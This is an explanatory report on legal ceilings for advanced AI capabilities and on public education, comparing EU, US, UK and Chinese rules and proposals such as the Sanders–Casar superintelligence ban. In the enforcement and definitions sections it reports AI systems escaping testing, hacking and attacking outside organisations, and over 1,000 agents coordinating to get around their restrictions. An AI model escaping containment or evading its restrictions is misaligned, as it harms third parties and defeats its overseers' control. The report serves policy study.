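# Legal ceilings on advanced AI capabilities and public education as governance tools

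## Capability ceilings and public education: the basic ideas

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed its own limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

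A capability ceiling is a legal limit on what an AI system may be able to do. A law can state the limit directly or through a quantity that a regulator can measure. Advocates of public education about AI's benefits and risks hope that voters who understand the technology will ask for such limits and defend them once they exist. It is an open question whether either tool, alone or combined with the other, can hold back the most advanced systems.

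Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes over time, and this matters to anyone drafting a law. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, matched or beat leading American models of its day, including GPT-4o. By late 2026 it was far behind. A statute that applies to "the frontier" therefore covers a different set of models each year, while a statute with a fixed numerical threshold covers every model above it, including those no longer at the frontier.

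### Five legal forms

An outright ban forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system. The superintelligence bill is a clear example. It would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because the ban applies to a capability, someone has to judge whether a given system has it, and that judgment may come only after the system exists.

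A fixed cap on a proxy avoids that judgment. The law limits a measurable quantity that stands in for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule for a coalition of states led by the United States and China, which would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate in advance whether a planned run is lawful. But as methods improve, the same number of operations produces more capability, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive each year.

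Under a conditional gate, a developer may cross a level only after showing that stated safeguards work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a law that includes such gates on the same day as OpenAI's post. He prefers them to caps on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his outline, in which regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He gave no values for the thresholds. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a similar gate for companies to adopt by agreement. Do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that companies would hold back until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain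 concrete milestone". How much a gate restricts developers depends almost entirely on how hard its test is, and a test that no developer can pass would amount to a ban, while one that every developer can pass would have no effect.

A rate limit governs the speed of AI development. Amodei's outline also includes one, under which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next generation. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors in a repeating loop. Casar replied that the country needs a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

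Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six turns of the loop a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). On the same assumption, that would allow about twenty-six turns a year. A waiting period doesn't limit the size of each step, and given enough years a developer could reach any level of capability. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* raised the idea of a different rate limit, on how much frontier capability could grow each year. That would limit the steps, but it requires an agreed unit of capability, which a waiting period mostly doesn't need.

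Ceilings are easily confused with trigger thresholds, above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as reporting or testing, but may still lawfully build the system. A 2025 Senate bill has roughly this structure. In the text on Congress.wiki, the developer of an "advanced" system has certain duties to a federal evaluation programme, such as disclosing details about training and architecture, and may not deploy the system while in breach of them. The fine is at least $1 million a day. The restriction on deployment enforces participation in the programme. As far as these provisions go, a developer who takes part has complied even if the result is poor.

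The same number can serve as a trigger or a ceiling. A law could require developers to file a report if they exceed 10^24 operations, or it could send them to prison for exceeding that level, so the phrase "a threshold of 10^24" could describe either rule. Scher and colleagues put two levels into one agreement. It bans all training above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, which is stricter than a pure trigger because the authorities can refuse. Below 10^22, developers have no duties.

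Real proposals combine these forms. The Sanders–Casar bill pairs its ban with a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and Amodei wants both a gate and a rate limit.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The quantity that Scher and colleagues would cap is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Two figures are enough to estimate it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, from which the model learns. The usual rule of thumb is:

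FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction takes about twice as many, or four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to tell 10^24 operations from 10^25.

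DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful example because its developer published the inputs. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts, of which any one token passes through only a few. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

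The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. Putting the full count into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many. A statute that relied on the formula would have to specify which count to use.

The token count can be checked against the reported processor time. The technical report gives 180,000 hours of training per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. The survey gives 2.788 million hours for all training, which leaves a little for the later stages. These figures all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other.

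DeepSeek's training run used about three times the compute allowed under the draft agreement's cap, so it would have been illegal. A developer training a model with 37 billion active parameters would reach the cap of 10^24 operations after roughly 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used. According to the survey, the training cost about $5.5 million. At the same price per operation, a run right at the cap would cost under $2 million, so the limit would affect far more than a handful of giant companies.

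OpenAI's proposal relies in part on a different proxy, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is more closely related to what the model can do, but the developer can measure it only after at least partly training the model.

### Four kinds of public education

When writing about his company's proposal, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. To make that decision, people need to know something about the issue, and there are at least four different ways to inform them.

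Schools and adult courses teach AI literacy, which means knowing how AI works, what it can do and what risks it carries. This is the slowest route, because a fourteen-year-old who takes such a course in 2026 cannot vote until 2030. A course may also spend most of its hours on using AI tools well and barely cover limits on AI capabilities.

Mass information campaigns use advertisements, videos, books and open letters to reach many people for a short time, usually in pursuit of a particular result. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued to general readers that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Later that year, Scher and colleagues note, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong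 public buy-in", which would give the public a say in lifting it as well as imposing it. Campaigns also meet counter-campaigns. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes critics who regard talk of an AI apocalypse as more hype for the industry.

Briefings for legislators skip the general public. The audience in the United States Congress is 535 people and their staff, so a small organisation can reach a large part of it. But a briefing cannot create pressure from voters, so a member it persuades may still see no reward in acting.

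Organisers of a citizens' panel typically choose a small group of people by lot, give them several days with experts of differing views, and ask them for recommendations. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A citizens' panel is one possible mechanism. Its members may learn a great deal, but the rest of the public learns almost nothing unless the press or a parliament takes up the result.

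### From information to the frontier

For education to constrain AI development, a whole chain of causes has to hold:

information → opinion → salience → law → compliance → effect on the frontier

People receive information that changes what they think. The issue then becomes more salient, meaning that it carries more weight when people vote or press their representatives. Legislators pass a law, developers obey it, and this changes what the most capable systems can do.

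Each link can fail. People may forget what they learned, or distrust whoever told them. They may tell a pollster that they favour a ban, then vote based on housing prices. Even if the issue becomes more salient, it may not lead to a law. The superintelligence bill, for example, was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and although Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterms, President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, as Rosario notes.

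A capability limit needs verification, a way for a regulator or another state to check that developers are complying. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's post does not settle who would do the checking or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

A ceiling may also achieve little even if everyone bound by it complies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but the agreement was not enforced elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but Scher and colleagues want a halt, so they have little reason to understate what a pause would achieve.

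As an illustration, if each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). The real links are surely not independent. A frightening accident could change public opinion and make the issue more salient at the same time, and a law that looks likely to work is easier to pass. Some laws also don't need the whole chain, since legislators sometimes act on a briefing, or at an industry's request, with little public interest either way.

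The first link can also hold but work against those who want limits. Ceilings have drawbacks, and an honest course or campaign would say so. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and Amodei cites the technology's great benefits as one of his reasons for opposing a full stop. Learning what AI might do for medicine could well make someone with a vague dread of it less willing to support a ban, while hearing what its own developers fear could make someone who thinks of it as a handy writing tool more willing. Which effect is larger probably depends on the audience and on what the teaching covers. A programme might lower support for a ceiling and still succeed as education.

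## What the laws in force require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws with specific rules for the largest AI models, but these laws still allow developers to build models of any size. The numerical thresholds in the laws set the point at which legal requirements begin to apply. The closest thing to a ceiling is a power that the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained in August 2026 and can use against individual models on the market.

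### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models "with systemic risk". This means roughly a danger that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that figure as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

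The legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model, despite its training compute, isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The compute threshold is ten times the cap Scher and colleagues propose, and DeepSeek-V3's training compute is only about a third of that threshold.

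The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But as more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, more companies exceed the threshold, and the Commission would have to raise it if it wanted to supervise only the frontier.

Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also lists duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's development, and to report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that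 supervises these models.

Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer. Signatories promise to define levels of risk in advance, partly in terms of what a model can do, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. But each developer sets its own levels and has to stop only if, by its own judgment, the risk is unacceptable. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

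Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act against a particular model. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows it to request that a developer mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but a request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". In principle, the Commission could therefore request the withdrawal of a model because it was too capable. However, developers could not know that limit in advance, and it would apply only after the model existed.

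Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

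The Act has a large gap for frontier models. It applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market fall outside it, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. People who worry about recursive self-improvement have in mind a company that trains a system far more capable than anything on sale, keeps it in its own laboratories and uses it to build the next one. Under these rules, that company might have no obligations under the Act.

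Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, raised the number of bans from eight to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the two additions, which took effect on 2 December, as bans on selling or using systems that generate non-consensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the bans also cover systems not made for this purpose, if they can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and their providers have not taken reasonable safety measures.

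This second rule is in effect a conditional gate, but it covers one narrow ability, and the ten bans don't extend the idea to designing a pathogen or improving AI itself. Still, the EU has now written a rule of this kind into law, and breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The digital rights group EDRi thinks legislators rushed the new bans, and in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) it complains that European companies may keep exporting systems that are illegal at home.

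### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission's AI Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool and intends to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. The other was mainly about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set concerned whether a model was too capable to be on sale.

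The Act is harder to apply to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission was looking into both companies, and lawyers were asking whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

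The companies may well contest that reading in court. Even if the courts accept it, the regulator would gain authority over an unreleased model only after the model had got out, although the law is meant to prevent such incidents.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to the same sources, the Commission's case is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A fine on that basis would punish careless testing but leave the companies free to build more capable models.

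### California and New York

California and New York were the first American states to legislate specifically on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure and about thirty times what DeepSeek used. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

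SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which can make a voluntary promise legally binding. If a company writes that it won't release a model with a certain dangerous ability until safeguards are ready, and then releases it anyway, California's attorney general can sue. But the company chooses what to promise, so a cautious developer that promises more has more ways to break the law than a careless one that promises little. The company can also change its framework later if it publishes its reasons.

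New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator and the courts would have enforced this condition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on such deployments and brought the act close to SB 53. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 keeps the 10^26 threshold and the duty to publish a framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

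Even the original bar would have applied only to deployment and put no ceiling on development, so a developer could have trained the model and kept it. Courts also decide what counts as "unreasonable" case by case, usually after something has gone wrong.

### Washington

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary federal review of advanced AI models before their release. It creates a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order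 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

This makes the order one of the few official texts with a direct test of capability instead of a proxy, but almost nothing depends on the result. A developer whose model scores highly may decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline. Since the test is classified, developers may not know where the threshold is. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* notes that a president can very easily revise or repeal an order, so the bar on licensing could also be removed.

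The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and the companies that signed it accepted no legal limit on what they may build.

The Congressional Research Service mentions one episode that fits badly with this light touch, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service gives no legal basis for the step. If the government can do this, the United States already has a sort of capability limit, applied by executive decision without a published standard. Such a limit lasts only as long as the people in office want it to, and it restricts who may use a model but lets the company keep it.

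Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, its duties are much like California's, with a public framework, a report with each new model and the same deadlines for reporting incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

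Unlike SB 53, the draft would require large developers to hire a licensed private auditor, who would check that they follow their framework and judge whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This would replace the developer's own standard with an outside one. How far it could hold back a dangerous model would depend on how the law defined "acceptable" and what happened after a bad audit. Auditors could refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek an injunction, so a court could conceivably block a release.

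For three years, the draft would also override any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. During that time, a state could not pass its own capability ceiling, because a ban on training a certain kind of system regulates development. Laws on the use or deployment of AI would remain in force, so New York could arguably have kept its original bar on deploying dangerous models, but a Californian cap on training compute would have been void.

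In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state ceiling might fall outside all three areas, although a developer would surely argue otherwise.

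On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The change would matter for ceilings because a state could present one as greater protection. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

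Obernolte hopes the House will pass the bill before the new Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what they will do about AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah with his own bill on safety protocols, objects to any three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel that Keith (2026) covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

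Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state law. The group is probably right that this requires a statute or a court ruling.

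### China

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have applied since August 2023. They set no compute threshold or capability limit. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators use this procedure to decide which chatbots may launch, so China controls public release more tightly than the United States does.

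That test, however, is mostly about content, such as whether a model's answers threaten state security or social stability. A very capable model could pass it easily if its answers were acceptable. The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which leaves laboratory work uncovered, as in Europe. Providers who break the rules can be ordered to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can face penalties under other laws on cybersecurity and data.

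### Duties to teach people about AI

The AI Act also contains a duty to educate, which the Omnibus of July 2026 loosened. From February 2025, Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy* explains that companies now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Under the new text, which 9am.works quotes, they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

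The original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty altogether, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The German learning platform AI Campus therefore welcomes the outcome in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment, while EDRi lists the duty among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened. Both views have merit, but a company could perhaps meet the new duty with a short training video that has no lasting effect. Article 4 also has no fine of its own. Member states set the penalties, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*.

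For a capability ceiling, the more important limitation is that Article 4 covers only employees and others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of risks and possible harm, but a bank clerk's course will most likely deal with customer data and wrong answers from a chatbot. There is little reason for it to cover whether anyone should build superintelligence.

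National programmes reach more people. Estonia's AI Leap, which began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils, gives pupils and teachers AI tools and shows them how to use the tools for learning. Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor (2018), explains how search, probability and neural networks operate, and its final chapter covers bias, privacy and jobs. The course also calls it naive to think that a superintelligence could emerge as an unintended result of AI development. A student who believed this would probably be less inclined to support a legal ceiling on AI capabilities.

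The literacy provisions in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft, which appear under the title "Workforce", also lean towards skills. They would fund research on school curricula, teacher training and scholarships. Grants for tools to measure AI literacy could help a government find out whether its courses teach citizens to judge AI's risks, but none of the programmes has teaching this as its main purpose. They prepare people to work with AI, and any effect on the politics of capability limits would be a by-product.

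### The laws compared

| Law or policy | Threshold | Is crossing it lawful? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 operations (presumption of high-impact capabilities) | Yes, with extra duties; the Commission may later request withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | None; ten listed practices | No, but the bans concern uses and specific outputs | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
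| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, with extra duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Yes, with extra duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capability | Yes; review is voluntary | None for declining review |
| White House Accord | No legal threshold | Yes | None |
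| Great American AI Act (draft only) | Most duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, with extra duties and audits | $1 million a day |
| China, Interim Measures of 2023 | None for compute or capability | Not applicable; public release can require an assessment and filing | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

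## Proposed ceilings

Current laws let developers build models of any capability if they carry out certain duties. Several proposals would take that freedom away. The strictest in the United States is the Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the largest models, and outlaw any system with certain traits that could lead to superintelligence.

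### The pause and the new department

The pause is the easiest part of the bill to apply because it depends on a numerical threshold. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The bill would require developers that cross this threshold to stop, whereas in Europe they take on extra duties. The pause would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which used less compute.

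The bill sets no end date. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the pause would last until a Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would be a cabinet department, so the president would nominate its head. In September, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An administration with that outlook could end the pause early by writing loose rules. If it refused to set up the department, the pause would formally continue, so even the bill's opponents would have a reason to get rules written.

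Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. The department would write the approval criteria later, so Congress would be voting for an approval requirement without knowing how hard it would be to meet.

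A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by individuals outside any company. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that an executive wanted to build superintelligence.

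The threat of prison gives executives a reason not to test their models, since a developer may learn that a system has a banned capability only after training it. The recklessness standard helps, because a jury could well treat a refusal to test as reckless in itself. A safe harbour for companies that promptly report any banned capability they find would probably help more.

The ban on superintelligence is permanent in that it has no expiry date, though a later Congress could repeal it like any other statute. Even so, its permanence has lost the bill some likely supporters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, but thinks a permanent ban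 by one country goes too far. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic ban would not depend on them.

### Defining superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

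The word "match" makes a large difference because many researchers use it to define a lower level of ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes one definition of AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed" the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The first version of the ban would therefore arguably have covered AGI too. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day the summary appeared, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, the sponsors were proposing to outlaw a product that had just been released.

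Changing "a broad range of domains" to "most domains" also narrows the ban. A system might outperform people at programming, chemistry, law and translation, which is surely a broad range, and still fall short in most fields. The later short definition also leaves out systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which the first version included. Without that provision, a company could keep a model just below the limit and argue that it is lawful, even if a little further training would take it past the limit.

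Both versions also count a system as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity. The first summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the United States government as an example. The later release drops "undermining" and adds the power to destroy humanity. The sponsors probably had good reason to drop "undermining", since it might have covered a system that was merely very good at propaganda.

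Even under the narrower definition, a court would have to decide whether to compare the system with an average adult, an expert in each field or the best person alive, and its choice would shift the date when systems reached the ceiling by years. It would also have to decide what counts as a domain. The AGI definition in the newsletter offers a possible method, which divides cognition into ten domains and scores AI systems on tests adapted from those for people. If a statute adopted that list, "most domains" would mean at least six. On these tests, models were proficient at mathematics and at reading and writing, but had critical deficits elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. A system could therefore be superhuman in five domains, and very dangerous, but remain lawful under the first test because its long-term memory was poor.

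Proposed ceilings also raise the question of what counts as one system. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an episode in July in which over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. A thousand copies of a model may achieve what one copy can't, so evaluators who tested only a single copy could miss the capability that the law is meant to forbid.

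The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill that would require developers to join a federal evaluation programme, has a definition with more parts. Congress Docket lists long-term autonomous operation and "superhuman cognitive performance" among them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the cognitive part as the ability to "match or exceed" human cognition, and adds a potential to self-modify to escape human control. The difference between the two descriptions of cognitive ability is easy to miss, but a system that only matched human cognition would meet LegisLetter's and not Congress Docket's.

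A definition that requires several traits is narrower than one that requires only one of them. Precision matters less in the 2025 bill, though, because most of its duties depend on a simpler category, systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of that category, subject to Congress's approval. The Sanders–Casar bill could use a similar procedure to update its definition of superintelligence without leaving the decision entirely to the new department.

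Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less clear. In September he announced that government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A court would still go by the definition in the statute, but voters could well take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on chatbots.

### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the American bill with a similar one in Britain. Labour MP Alex Sobel is behind the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is not yet law, and bills from individual MPs seldom pass without the government's support. Like the American bill, it relies on criminal offences, but it defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to human authorities.

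This approach avoids most of the difficulties of comparing machines with people. Nobody has to count domains or choose an average adult, and a system with narrow but extremely dangerous skills would still be covered. However, the threat a system poses also depends on the state's defences. The same model might bring down a state with poor computer security but do little harm to one with good security. The legal limit on AI would therefore rise as governments improved their defences, though this isn't obviously a flaw.

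Testing for such a threat is harder. Evaluators can't let a system try to overthrow a government, so they have to infer the danger from simulations and narrower abilities such as hacking and persuasion. The definition may also not cover a system that far surpasses human understanding but shows no sign of hostility. In its November proposal, OpenAI worries about this case because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system (one that does what they intend) if they couldn't understand it.

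### The precursor traits and AI already in use

In practice, the American bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason examined the bill's wording in November 2026. The bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions and hacking into computers. Roll Call also mentions giving "uplift" to people designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

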